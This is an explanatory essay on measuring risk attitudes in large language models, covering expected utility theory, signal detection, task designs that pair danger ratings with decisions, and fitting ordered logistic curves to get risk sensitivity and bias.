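# Measuring risk attitudes in large language models from stated beliefs and decisions

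## What a risk attitude is, and why belief must be separated from choice

An agent's risk attitude is how cautiously it acts at a given level of perceived risk. Psychologists and economists have measured risk attitudes in people since at least the 1960s. Researchers have recently begun to measure them in large language models because people now use these models in work where a wrong decision can injure someone or lose a lot of money. One way is to ask a model to rate how dangerous different situations are and decide what to do in each, and then fit a curve that relates its decisions to its ratings.

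Suppose two models read the notes on the same patient and both send the patient to emergency care. One rates the danger at 80 out of 100, the other at 30. The first model's rating is enough to explain its choice, since almost any agent that rated the danger so high would do the same. The second model rated the danger low and sent the patient anyway, which looks like caution. Someone who recorded only the actions would judge the two models equally cautious.

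The difference matters for the next patient. If both models rate that patient's danger at 30, the second will presumably choose emergency care again. The first may not, but its decision at 80 doesn't show what it would do at 30, and it could be just as cautious as the second. To find out, a researcher needs many cases from each model, spread over the range of stated danger.

### Expected utility and risk aversion

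In ordinary speech a risk is the possibility of something bad, and it grows with both the likelihood and the badness. A belief, for present purposes, is an agent's estimate of how things stand or how dangerous they are, and a decision is the action it picks. The standard theory of how the two should fit together is expected utility theory. Utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is. To get the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

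EU(option) = p₁·u(outcome₁) + p₂·u(outcome₂) + …

An agent that follows the theory picks the option with the highest total. The theory therefore needs probabilities (what the agent believes) and utilities (what it wants) as separate inputs.

Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* illustrates risk aversion with a coin-flip gamble to win or lose £5,000. The average payoff is zero, so someone who cared only about average money would be indifferent, but a risk-averse person turns the gamble down. Expected utility theory accounts for this with a concave utility function, in which each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. For example, a person with £10,000 whose utility is the square root of wealth has a utility of 100 if they decline. Accepting gives an even chance of about 122.5 (at £15,000) or 70.7 (at £5,000), which averages 96.6. The person therefore declines, and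 would pay up to about £670 to avoid the gamble, because a certain £9,330 also has a utility of 96.6.

It is disputed whether the bend in that curve represents an attitude to *risk*. Critics whom Stefánsson discusses imagine two people who both value every pound equally, yet one is eager for an even bet of £100 and the other refuses it. The critics' explanation is that one enjoys gambling and the other detests it. Expected utility theory cannot accommodate this difference, because it implies that anyone with a straight-line utility function is indifferent to the bet. The theory also has implausible implications for large bets. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that an expected utility maximiser who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105, at every level of wealth, must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum, however large. Economists have traditionally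 replied that the utility function only has to represent choices, and need not describe what goes on in a person's head. That is adequate for predicting choices, but less helpful for explaining why an agent made them.

### When nobody supplies the probabilities

Lottery tests are convenient because the experimenter states the odds. If two people face the same 50–50 gamble and choose differently, the experimenter can attribute the difference to what they want, provided both believe the stated odds. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave such tests to two language models in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* and found both more risk-averse than the human participants.

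Most real tasks don't come with odds attached. Economists, following Frank Knight, reserve the word "risk" for choices in which the agent knows the probabilities, or can sensibly act as if it did, and use "uncertainty" for the rest. A roulette player knows that the ball lands on number 5 with probability 1/37. Someone who bets on a football match has to judge whether the hot-headed midfielder will get sent off. Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, is much more like the football match. So is investing. (The literature on language models mostly says "risk" for both, and the looser usage is the convenient one here.)

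Once the agent has to judge the probabilities itself, its choice alone no longer reveals its preferences. For example, an agent that maximises expected utility and counts a missed emergency as four times as bad as an unnecessary referral will refer any patient it thinks has more than a 20% chance of an emergency. If it counts the two mistakes as equally bad, it will refer only above 50%. An observer who knows how the agent weighs the mistakes can therefore infer from a referral that its estimate was above 20% in the first case or 50% in the second. Without knowing the weights, the observer can't tell whether the agent thought an emergency was likely or thought it less likely but was more concerned about missing one.

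*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical model that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The model may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat the questions as a burden on the patient. A developer would see the same transcript in both cases but would need a different remedy for each.

### Perceived risk in human research

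Psychologists met this problem in people long before anyone met it in software. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, dealt with it by asking respondents about the risk as they saw it. Their model is a simple sum:

Preference(X) = a · (expected benefit of X) + b · (perceived risk of X) + c

They call the coefficient *b* perceived-risk attitude. A negative *b* means that, with expected benefit held fixed, the riskier an activity seems to a person, the more that person avoids it. They contrast this with conventional risk attitude, which is just a label for how much risk a person appears to take.

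In the second of their three studies, 121 students rated 50 activities, including bungee jumping, cheating on an exam and disagreeing with one's father. They used five-point scales to rate how likely they were to do each activity, how risky it was, and how much benefit they expected. The researchers then fitted a separate regression for each person, predicting likelihood from perceived risk and expected benefit. In the financial domain, the average coefficients were 0.20 for benefit and −0.28 for risk, with an intercept of 2.92. If two people with exactly these values both expect a benefit of 3 from an investment, but one rates its risk at 2 and the other at 4, the formula gives likelihoods of 2.96 and 2.40. The second person looks more risk-averse, but the two have the same attitude to perceived risk and differ only in how risky they think the investment is.

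Much of the variation in respondents' choices came from differences in how they perceived the risks and benefits. Judged by behaviour alone, no respondent was risk-averse in all five domains (financial, health and safety, recreational, ethical, social), and only four were risk-seeking in all five. Respondents were far more alike in how they reacted to perceived risk. Across all 50 activities, 107 of 116 had a significantly negative coefficient on perceived risk (*b*). Students who said they would do risky things mostly thought those things were not very risky, or were well worth the risk. Weber and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that entrepreneurs, who look like risk-lovers to outsiders, differ from other managers in being overly optimistic about the risks.

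These results are correlational, as Weber and colleagues acknowledge, so they leave open whether seeing less risk leads people to act or whether willingness to act affects how they see the risk. There is some sign of a shared feeling behind the ratings, because people who expected more benefit from an activity also tended to see less risk in it (an average correlation of −0.46), although in most real settings bigger risks go with bigger benefits. The sign of *b* was stable but its size was not, since how strongly perceived risk put a person off in one domain did not predict how strongly it did so in another. The definition of a risk attitude should therefore leave stability across domains as something to test.

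### Discrimination and the placing of a criterion

The other ancestor is signal detection theory, which came out of statistics and the psychology of perception in the early 1950s. It applies when someone has to give a yes-or-no answer based on noisy evidence. The answers depend on how well the person can tell the two states of the world apart and on the criterion, which is how much evidence the person requires before saying yes.

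In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, two people study 25 faces and then see them mixed with 25 new ones. The first person correctly recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly "recognises" 16% of the new ones. The second recognises 98% of the old faces but also half of the new ones. The standard measure of discrimination, *d′*, is the difference between these two rates after each is converted to standard-deviation units, and it is about 2.0 for both people. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, their memories are therefore equally good, and the second person scores lower overall (74% correct, compared with 84%) because they say yes on weaker evidence.

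Researchers in emergency medicine have used this split for some time. In *Sources of non-compliance with clinical practice guidelines in trauma triage*, Mohan, Rosengart and colleagues (2012) gave 30 written cases to 168 emergency physicians and used logistic regression to model the probability that each physician would transfer a patient to a trauma centre. The slope measured discrimination, meaning how closely transfers followed the official guidelines, and the intercept gave the physician's threshold for transfer. The median physician failed to transfer 80% of the patients who qualified. That figure could have come from poor discrimination or from reluctance to transfer, and the regression showed both. The slope was weak, at 0.77, and the threshold of 1.45 favoured keeping patients where they were. The two problems need different remedies, because discrimination depends on knowledge and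 quick intuitive judgement, whereas a threshold also reflects incentives, local norms and attitudes to the guidelines.

Such a threshold may not carry over from a simulation to practice. Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, compared physicians' behaviour in a simulated emergency department with their real patient records. Discrimination in the simulation correlated moderately with discrimination in practice among physicians who saw many severe injuries (0.46). Thresholds showed no reliable correlation (0.22, with a confidence interval that included zero), but only 38 physicians had usable records, so the study could easily have missed a modest one. The result matters here because the threshold is the component that most resembles a risk attitude, and measurements on language models also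 come from simulated tasks.

Like the 2012 regression, the method for language models estimates a slope and a position, but its input is the model's own rating of the danger instead of the correct answer according to the guidelines. A steep slope therefore means that the model's decisions closely follow its ratings, not that it is good at spotting sick patients. A model could rate every patient wrongly and still act strictly on those ratings.

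### The chain from observation to decision

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, lay out four stages, which they apply to a drone task, a triage task and an investment task:

observations → factual belief → contextual belief → risk decision

In triage, the observations might be an oxygen saturation of 86% and 28 breaths a minute. The factual belief is the model's estimate of the hidden fact behind them, such as respiratory failure. The contextual belief is an overall rating, from 0 to 100, of how much danger the patient is in. The risk decision is the urgency level the model assigns.

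Sun and colleagues use the term "risk attitude" only for the last link in the chain, from contextual belief to risk decision. They do this to separate a model that misreads risk from one that prefers a certain posture towards it. Two models may read the same vital signs, arrive at similar ratings and still assign different urgency levels, one to avoid missing a patient who is about to deteriorate and the other to save scarce beds. If a model mistakes respiratory failure for a panic attack, the error occurs earlier in the chain and should show up in its rating.

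This is close to the perceived-risk attitude of Weber and colleagues, but it leaves out the expected benefit term in their equation. The danger rating is the only input to Sun and colleagues' regression, so if one model expects emergency care to do more good than another does, that difference will look like a difference in caution. A rating of "80 out of 100" is also a judgement of overall danger, not a probability, and may already include how bad the outcome would be. It therefore can't be put directly into the expected utility formula.

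Yamin and colleagues point out that a model's answer to a question about probability may be an isolated piece of text, unconnected to anything else the model does. The evidence so far is fairly encouraging for strong models. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in each of three domains, and tested whether a single hidden number per case could account for all the answers. For the most capable models it largely could, and their stated probabilities measured that number relatively well. Weaker models did much worse. But these were probabilities of definite events, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, and an overall danger rating is vaguer. Until someone has tested a given model on a given task, "belief" is best read as "the rating the model stated".

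### Who wants the measurement

Weber and colleagues note that if the only goal is to predict a person's behaviour, it doesn't matter whether belief or attitude causes it, as long as the future resembles the past. If a hospital tests a model on the same kind of patients it will later use the model for, it could count how often the model refers them, without separating belief from attitude.

Separating belief from choice helps when the hospital wants to change the model's behaviour or use it somewhere new. If a triage model sends too many people to emergency care because it overestimates danger, it needs better clinical judgement, and telling it to be less cautious would only hide the error. If its danger ratings are accurate but it still refers nearly everyone, more medical training data may do nothing. The separation also matters to an investment firm, because two models that agree on how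 turbulent the market is may still put very different shares of a client's money into volatile assets, and the client has presumably said how much risk is acceptable. An operator who lets a model act on its own wants to know how much danger it has to see before it stops to ask, especially in situations nobody has tested, and a record of past actions alone can't show that.

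## Designing tasks that record both a belief and a decision

Each trial produces two numbers, a danger rating and a decision, and how the researcher obtains them largely determines what the fitted curve can mean. The three tasks that Sun and colleagues built are a useful running example because they differ in the timing of the rating and the kind of decision.

### The three tasks

In the drone task, the model flies a simulated drone across a grid of 10 rows and 20 columns. The drone starts at the left edge of row 5 and must reach the right edge of the same row within 100 steps. At each step the model moves it up, down, left or right, and a hidden wind may then push it up to three columns to either side. Walls block some cells. Every step drains 1% of the battery, and hitting a wall drains another 2%. Sun and colleagues vary from trial to trial the strength and gustiness of the wind, the density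 of the walls, and how often and how far the drone drifts.

The model receives a text description of its position, its battery level, its collisions so far, a 3×3 map of the surrounding cells, and a comparison of its expected and actual positions after its last move. It replies with an action, a short reason and a number labelled "belief". Sun and colleagues convert this number into an estimate of the wind drift, the factual belief in this task. But the prompt never defines the number as drift, and its only belief-like scale is a "Current Risk Estimate" that runs from safe to dangerous, so a model would probably interpret the number as a danger rating. The main results don't depend on this number, but anyone studying factual beliefs would have to reword the question.

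The danger rating for the main analysis comes after the flight. The model receives a summary (number of steps, reason for ending, remaining battery, collisions) and the full step history, and rates the overall danger of the environment from 0 to 100. The decision is a summary of how the model flew, which Sun and colleagues call the strategy index:

SI = log[(VCR + ε) / (HPR + ε)]

The index includes only steps with actual drift. VCR is the share of those steps on which the model moved up or down, and HPR is the share on which it moved right, towards the goal. The constant ε is one millionth and keeps the formula defined when either share is zero. A positive index counts as cautious and a negative one as aggressive. If the model makes four vertical and sixteen rightward moves in twenty steps with drift, the index is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39. If it makes ten of each, the index is 0.

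In the triage task, the model monitors a simulated adult patient for up to 9 to 12 time steps. The vital signs are noisy, and the patient's severity is hidden and can change. At every step, the model gives a Patient Risk Score from 0 to 100, then either keeps watching or ends the task by assigning a level on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level urgency scale that most US emergency departments use. Level 1 is for patients who need a lifesaving intervention immediately, and level 5 is for patients who can wait. The last risk score is the contextual belief, and the assigned level is the decision. Choosing when to stop watching is also a decision, since waiting provides more evidence but delays treatment. The analysis does not include this choice.

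In the investment task, the model receives 60 past values for each of three assets with low, medium and high volatility (the typical size of their price swings). The simulated market is turbulent about 40% of the time, with swings a little over twice as large as in calm periods. In a single reply, the model labels each asset's trend as up, flat or down, rates the overall market risk from 0 to 100, and divides its money among the three assets. This division is the model's decision, and Sun and colleagues treat the share in the high-volatility asset as the main sign of risk-taking.

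### Turning decisions into five categories

A strategy index, an urgency level and a set of portfolio weights cannot be compared directly, so Sun and colleagues express all three on a scale from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive). The triage urgency levels need no conversion, because there are already five of them and the most urgent counts as the most cautious.

For the other two tasks, Sun and colleagues pool the trials of all agents and apply K-means clustering, which sorts data into a chosen number of groups, in this case five. The procedure starts with five provisional centres, assigns every data point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Sun and colleagues then rank the groups by average strategy index in the drone task and by average high-volatility share in the investment task.

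Pooling puts all agents on the same scale. If each model had its own clusters, its riskiest portfolios would land in category 5 even if they were cautious compared with every other agent's. The drawback is that an agent's category depends on which other agents took part. For a simplified example, suppose portfolios are sorted into two categories by their high-volatility share alone. Model A invests 10% and 20% in two trials, and model B invests 30% and 40%. K-means puts A's choices in the cautious group and B's in the aggressive group, with the border at 25%. If model C is added and invests 80% and 90%, the border moves to 55%, and B's unchanged choices fall in the cautious group.

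The same thing can happen when a researcher adds newer models to the pool or leaves out a model that behaved oddly. If the pool includes the 100 people who did the same tasks, their choices also affect the borders for the models. A researcher who wants to compare results across studies can fix the borders in advance (say, at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in the volatile asset), or compute the clusters once on a reference group and use the same borders in every study.

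Clustering also works badly with the formula for the strategy index. A flight with twenty windy steps, all to the right, has an index of −13.8. Replacing one of those steps with a vertical move raises the index to −2.9, and replacing ten raises it to 0. The first vertical move therefore changes the index by almost 11, and the next nine together change it by about 3. K-means groups points by distance, so it is likely to put flights with no vertical moves in a category of their own, leaving the other categories to cover most of the remaining variety. The value −13.8 is an artefact of the ε that Sun and colleagues chose. With ε set to 0.01, the same flight would have scored −4.6.

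A milder problem with the portfolio categories is that the clustering uses all three weights, but the ranking uses only the high-volatility weight. A portfolio with 70% in the low-volatility asset, 20% in the medium one and 10% in the high one has the same high-volatility weight as a portfolio with 20%, 70% and 10%, though the second is clearly riskier. If the two fall into different groups, the ranking of those groups by caution will depend on tiny differences in that weight.

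### When to ask about the danger

In going from observation to decision, a model forms a belief before it decides. The drone task reverses this order, since the model rates the danger only after the flight, when it sees a list of its collisions.

Suppose two models fly through the same walls in the same wind. One flies straight and hits four walls, while the other goes around them and hits none. Afterwards, the first might rate the danger at 80 and the second at 40, even if both would have rated it at 60 before the flight. The data would then pair reckless flying with high perceived danger, which could flatten or even reverse the curve. The opposite bias is also possible, because a long, roundabout flight can make the environment seem difficult. The prompt may encourage this, since it includes an instruction to evaluate the "difficulty" of the environment, followed by a request for a danger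 rating.

A belief that a model states after a decision may well be more accurate, since the model has seen more by then, but it cannot have guided the decision. Most of the evidence on timing concerns verbal confidence, the probability of being right that a model states in words or numbers. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that verbal confidence predicted correctness somewhat better when models gave it after answering than before. *CALIBER* (2026) makes clear that these are answers to different questions, because a model estimates its chance of solving the problem before answering and the chance that its particular answer is right afterwards. A danger rating given after a flight is likewise partly a judgement of how that flight went.

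Models also seem to judge their own output differently from other people's. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open-weight models a question with a proposed answer, placed either in the model's own turn or in the user's. When asked for their confidence as a percentage, the models rated the same answers 18 points higher on average if they appeared in the model's turn. The gap ranged from under 2 points to 35, depending on the model. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports a related bias, in which a model becomes more convinced of its earlier answer when it can see that answer. The same might happen with danger ratings. One could easily test this by showing the model the same flight log as another pilot's and checking whether the rating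 changes.

The investment task avoids the problem of hindsight because the model rates the risk at the time of the decision. Sun and colleagues argue that such a rating reflects the model's active assessment and not a later rationalisation. By that standard, their own drone rating is weaker. But a language model writes from left to right, so the risk rating is already in its reply when it writes the portfolio. After writing "80", it may cut the volatile share simply because a risky portfolio would look inconsistent with a high risk rating. A model that reasons before it replies can also choose the portfolio first and then find a rating to match. Either way, a steep curve could show little more than the model's ability to keep its two answers consistent. The same objection applies to triage, because the model gives the final score and the urgency level at the same time.

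How much a belief moves in the company of a decision is measurable. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, gave six small open models 200 cases, such as a student who might drop out. They asked for the probability of the event five times without mentioning any action and averaged the answers. In a fresh context they then presented the same case with costs attached to each mistake, and asked for a probability and an action together. The costs say nothing about whether the student will drop out, so the probability should stay where it was. It will still vary a little at random, and they worked out how large an average shift to expect from chance alone:

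floor = √(2/π) · √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

σ_C is the random spread of a belief stated alongside a decision, and σ_A is the spread of a belief stated on its own, whose variance is divided by five because five such statements are averaged. If both spreads are 0.05, the floor is about 0.044, or 4.4 points on a 100-point scale, so an average shift of 4 points would be no evidence of distortion. After removing this noise, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues found shifts of 16 to 24 points when the models answered directly. Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably reduce the shifts. The models tested were small, and stated beliefs may be much steadier in the strongest models, but the test is easy to repeat on any model.

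### Separate contexts and supplied probabilities

Asking for the rating and the decision in separate conversations keeps one question from affecting the answer to the other. In experiments with people, a question about beliefs can change what they do next, and they can't forget it. A language model in a fresh context has no memory of the question, so Yamin and colleagues use separate contexts in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to triage in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care in one query, which deliberately left out costs, thresholds and any later action, and for a recommendation in another. They could also check the stated probabilities against physicians' judgements, which is not possible with an overall danger rating.

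Collecting the rating and the decision in separate runs has its own drawback. If a model would rate the same patient at 40 in one run and 60 in the next, a single rating is a noisy measure of the belief behind its decision, and the fitted slope will be too shallow. Averaging several ratings for each case reduces this problem, but it does not help if the model bases its decision on a detail that it did not use in its ratings.

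Long tasks need a slightly different design because a fresh prompt would lack the history that has built up by, for example, step 30 of a drone flight. A researcher can copy the conversation at that point, ask the model in the copy how dangerous the rest of the route looks, and continue the flight in the original conversation. This would give a danger rating from before the relevant moves without letting the question affect them.

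A danger rating may partly reflect a model's readiness to act, even when it is collected before the decision and separately from it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and state their confidence before telling them that they could withhold the answer. In nearly every comparison, stated confidence predicted whether a model would later withhold its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. If the same is true of danger ratings, a model inclined to send patients to emergency care may also rate them as sicker, and no rearrangement of the questions will fully separate how sick it thinks they are from its attitude to risk.

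Another approach is to supply the probability. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) told models, for example, that 91% of loan applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved, and then observed whether they acted on their own prediction or passed the case to a human. This resembles a lottery test in which every model faces the same odds. It suits a researcher who cares only about risk attitude, provided the model accepts the figure and does not mix it with its own impression of the case. It does not show how a model acts on its own reading of a situation, which is what an operator will mostly rely on.

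### Whether the decisions measure caution

A well-timed rating is useful only if the decision reflects caution. In each of the three tasks there is some reason to doubt that it does, especially in the drone task.

The strategy index treats up and down moves as corrections for the wind. But the wind pushes the drone along its row, so only left and right moves can cancel the drift. If the wind blows the drone backwards, the correction is to move right, which the index counts as aggressive. If the wind blows the drone too far forward, the correction is to move left, which the index counts as neither cautious nor aggressive.

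Vertical moves get the drone round walls. The start and the goal are on the same row, so the model needs no vertical moves on an empty map. It needs many on a map full of walls, which it will presumably also rate as more dangerous. A model with no attitude to risk that simply went round obstacles would therefore appear more cautious at higher danger ratings, and the regression would fit reasonably well. A researcher could check for this by keeping the walls fixed and changing only the wind. If the index barely changes, it is measuring route-finding. A choice between a short route through a narrow gap and a longer one through open space might be a better measure of risk attitude.

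The difficulty with triage is that the urgency level may only restate the risk score. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) describes how nurses should assign the level. Patients who need an immediate lifesaving intervention get level 1. Those who are at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress get level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resources the patient will need: several for level 3, one for level 4, none for level 5. The nurse may then raise the urgency after checking the patient's vital signs.

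At the urgent end, the level is a judgement of danger. The Emergency Nurses Association tells nurses that the level "should reflect the patient's current risk". In the simulation, a typical patient with respiratory failure has an oxygen saturation of 86% and responds only to voice. The handbook's examples for level 1 include a saturation below 90% with other signs of respiratory trouble. A model that rates this patient at 95 and assigns level 1 has followed the rules, and its attitude to risk had little effect on the decision.

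For less urgent patients, the levels mostly measure workload. Someone who has hurt an ankle and needs an X-ray is a level 4, and someone who needs an X-ray and blood tests is a level 3, even if neither is in danger. If one model assigns level 3 where another assigns level 4, the first may only have predicted one more test.

Sun and colleagues list saving scarce beds as a reason to assign a less urgent level, but the Emergency Nurses Association considers this a misuse of the scale. It warns that nurses in crowded departments have tended to set levels according to bed availability, and it removed wording from the handbook to discourage this. The scale still leaves room for judgement, since studies cited in the handbook found that assigned levels were only 59% accurate, and a model's caution could show in borderline cases. But a cleaner test would use a decision that is not defined by danger,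 such as whether to give this patient the last free bed. The triage task also penalises under-triage more heavily than over-triage, and because Sun and colleagues do not print the prompt, it is unclear whether it stated this. If it did, some of the models' caution may have been a response to the penalty.

The investment decision, which seems the most natural of the three, reveals a trade-off only if the volatile asset offers higher returns to compensate for its risk. The parameter table lists a single expected log-return of 0.0008 per step, apparently for all three assets. A log-return is the logarithm of the ratio of one price to the previous one, and log-returns add up over time. If so, the median growth over 60 steps is about 4.9% for every asset. The typical deviation from this would be about 5 percentage points for the low-volatility asset and 12 for the high-volatility one in a market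 that stayed calm throughout, and about 11 and 26 in one that stayed turbulent.

Assets with equal average log-returns do not have quite equal average payoffs, because a lucky run compounds to a gain larger than the loss from an equally unlucky run. Over 60 steps, average growth would be 5.7% for the high-volatility asset and 5.0% for the low-volatility one in the calm market, and 8.6% and 5.5% in the turbulent market. The volatile asset therefore offers a slightly higher average return, and the difference is oddly larger in the turbulent market. A cautious investor would presumably still hold little of it, but a large holding would be hard to interpret as a willingness to accept risk for a higher return.

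The model is given only 60 noisy values, not these parameters, so it can't reliably estimate the underlying growth and has to rely on assumptions about volatile assets or on the recent trend. The prompt makes it label each trend before it invests. If it writes "up" for the volatile asset and then puts half the money there, it may be expecting a gain. The human studies include this expectation as the expected-benefit term, but the regression leaves it out. A researcher could state the expected returns in the prompt, with a clear premium for volatility, or ask the model what return it expects from each asset and add the answers to the regression.

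### A design checklist

Some of these precautions cost only a few more model calls, and others need a decision before the first trial.

- Vary the actual risk, and vary its ingredients separately. If walls and wind always get worse together, nobody can tell which of them the ratings and the decisions are responding to.

- Make sure that the ratings span the scale. A wide range of real danger doesn't guarantee this, since a model may rate every patient between 60 and 85, and the curve below 60 would then be guesswork. A pilot run will show whether the task needs milder or more severe cases.

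- Repeat each case in a fresh context. Sun and colleagues ran three fixed conditions per task 30 times each, with the memory reset, as well as 100 trials per task with randomised conditions. The fixed runs show how noisy a model is, but they can't replace varied cases: Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no measurable variation in its drone ratings within a condition, so 30 repeats gave only one point on the belief scale.

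- Randomise the order of the questions and, where the task allows it, of the evidence. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found that the order of probability questions substantially changed the estimates of both models it tested. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), the same evidence in a different order could lead a model to a different outcome. In *Ask WhAI* (2025), a simulated paediatrician's belief in a diagnosis depended on the order in which other simulated specialists saw the patient. The investment prompt always lists the safest asset first and asks for the risk rating before the portfolio.

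- Use several wordings of both the belief question and the decision. Wording sometimes matters very little, and rephrasing the scenario had no detectable effect in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*. But when Yamin and colleagues told models that a squared-error score would apply to their probabilities, the answers from Llama 4 Scout changed far more than they did between repeats, while those from the other models they tested did not. For decisions, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues wrote each choice in eight ways, including as an insurance purchase and as a bet, with the same best action at any given belief.

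- Collect some trials with the rating and the decision in one reply and some with the two in separate contexts. If the curves agree, the single reply is probably good enough for the rest of the study.

- Fix the category borders before looking at the results, and keep the raw index or portfolio weights so that others can redraw them.

- Record which trials drop out. Sun and colleagues exclude trials with a missing or unreadable rating, which is reasonable, but if a model tends to refuse or break the format in the most dangerous cases, the trials that remain will misrepresent how it acts there.

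## Fitting the curve and computing sensitivity and bias

The data for each model are pairs of a danger rating x, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a decision Y in one of five categories from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive). Ordered logistic regression estimates the probability of each category at each rating, using only the order of the categories. A linear regression of Y on x would treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, and it could predict values outside the scale, such as 0.4 or 6.

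### Odds, log-odds and the logistic function

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, p/(1 − p). A probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4, 50% to odds of 1, and 20% to odds of 0.25. The log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds: 1.39, 0 and −1.39 for the same three probabilities. Log-odds can take any value, so a straight line can describe them without predicting a probability below 0 or above 1.

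The logistic function turns log-odds back into a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function converts log-odds of −3, −1, 1 and 3 to probabilities of 4.7%, 26.9%, 73.1% and 95.3%. Increasing the log-odds from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 23 percentage points, while increasing them from 5 to 6 raises it by less than half a point.

### The ordered model and its signs

Sun and colleagues fit the standard ordered model separately to each agent in each task:

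logit P(Y ≤ k | x) = θ_k − βx,  for k = 1, 2, 3, 4

The left side is the log-odds that the decision falls in category k or a more cautious one, given a rating of x. Four equations are enough because every decision is in category 5 or below. The constants θ₁ < θ₂ < θ₃ < θ₄ are the cut-points, and the slope β is the same in all four equations.

If a model becomes more cautious as its danger rating rises, P(Y ≤ k) must rise with x. The formula subtracts βx, so β must be negative. The more negative β is, the more strongly decisions respond to the rating, which Sun and colleagues call risk sensitivity. With β = −8, for example, a rise of 10 points in the danger rating multiplies the odds of a decision in category k or below by e^0.8, or about 2.2. This multiplier is the same for every k, which is why statisticians call this the proportional odds model.

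One can also picture the formula as a hidden score, βx plus random noise, on a line that the cut-points divide into five intervals. With β = −8, the score falls from near 0 at a rating of 0 to near −8 at a rating of 100, passing through the cut-points on the way. The language model need not compute any such score.

Software packages use different signs in the formula. The formula in SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure* adds the slope term instead of subtracting it, so the same data would give a slope of +8. R's polr function subtracts it, and R Documentation's *polr* notes that the opposite sign is common elsewhere. Johnson (2011), in *Ordinal Outcomes Regression*, ran the same survey data on political ideology and views of the economy through four routines. Three gave a slope of −0.28 and SAS gave 0.28, while one of the two R routines reversed the signs of the cut-points. All four were correct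 for the formula they used. Johnson knew of at least two dissertation chapters that were completely wrong because the author had misunderstood the software's convention. A simple safeguard is to compute the expected decision at a low and a high rating and see which is more cautious.

Sun and colleagues used statsmodels, a Python library that subtracts the slope term, but its results are easy to misread. According to Perktold's *Source code for statsmodels.miscmodels.ordinal_model*, the default is a probit model, which uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one and typically gives slopes 1.6 to 1.8 times smaller. The library also stores the first cut-point unchanged but each later one as the logarithm of its gap from the previous one, so cut-points of −7, −5, −3 and −1 appear in the raw output as −7, 0.69, 0.69 and 0.69. The slope also depends on the units of x, so a slope of −8 on a 0-to-1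 scale becomes −0.08 on a 0-to-100 scale.

### From the fitted model to the area

In a model with β = −8 and those same cut-points (−7, −5, −3 and −1), a rating of 0.5 gives category 1 log-odds of −7 + 4 = −3, which is a probability of 4.7%. The log-odds of category 2 or below are −1, or 26.9%, so category 2 alone has a probability of 22.2%. The same method gives 46.2% for category 3, 22.2% for category 4 and 4.7% for category 5.

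To summarise these five probabilities in one number, one can take the expected category, the average decision if the model faced that rating many times. It has a short formula:

E[Y] = 5 − [P(Y ≤ 1) + P(Y ≤ 2) + P(Y ≤ 3) + P(Y ≤ 4)]

The formula works because a decision in category 5 adds 0 to the bracket, one in category 4 adds 1, one in category 3 adds 2, and so on.

| Danger rating x | P(Y ≤ 1) | P(Y ≤ 2) | P(Y ≤ 3) | P(Y ≤ 4) | Expected category |
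|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.047 | 0.269 | 4.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 0.953 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 1.32 |

The expected category traces a falling curve as x goes from 0 to 1. Risk attitude bias is the area under that curve. Since the belief scale has a length of 1, the area is also the average height of the curve, so it lies between 1 and 5, and a lower value means more caution. Sun and colleagues compute it numerically from 201 evenly spaced points, but there is an exact formula. The derivative of ln(1 + e^z) is σ(z), so the area under each cumulative probability is

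∫₀¹ σ(θ_k − βx) dx = [ln(1 + e^(θ_k − β)) − ln(1 + e^(θ_k))] / (−β)

and the bias is 5 minus the sum of the four. In the example, the first term is [ln(1 + e¹) − ln(1 + e⁻⁷)] / 8 = 0.164. The others are 0.380, 0.620 and 0.836. They add up to 2.00, so the area is 3.00. (If β is exactly zero the formula divides by zero, but the curve is then flat and its height is the answer.)

The slope and the area can't replace each other. Raising every cut-point by 1.6 moves the curve 20 points to the left, so the model acts at a rating of 30 as it previously did at 50. The area falls to 2.35, but the slope doesn't change. A model with a slope of 0 and cut-points of −3, −1, 1 and 3 also has an area of 3.00, although it ignores its danger ratings completely.

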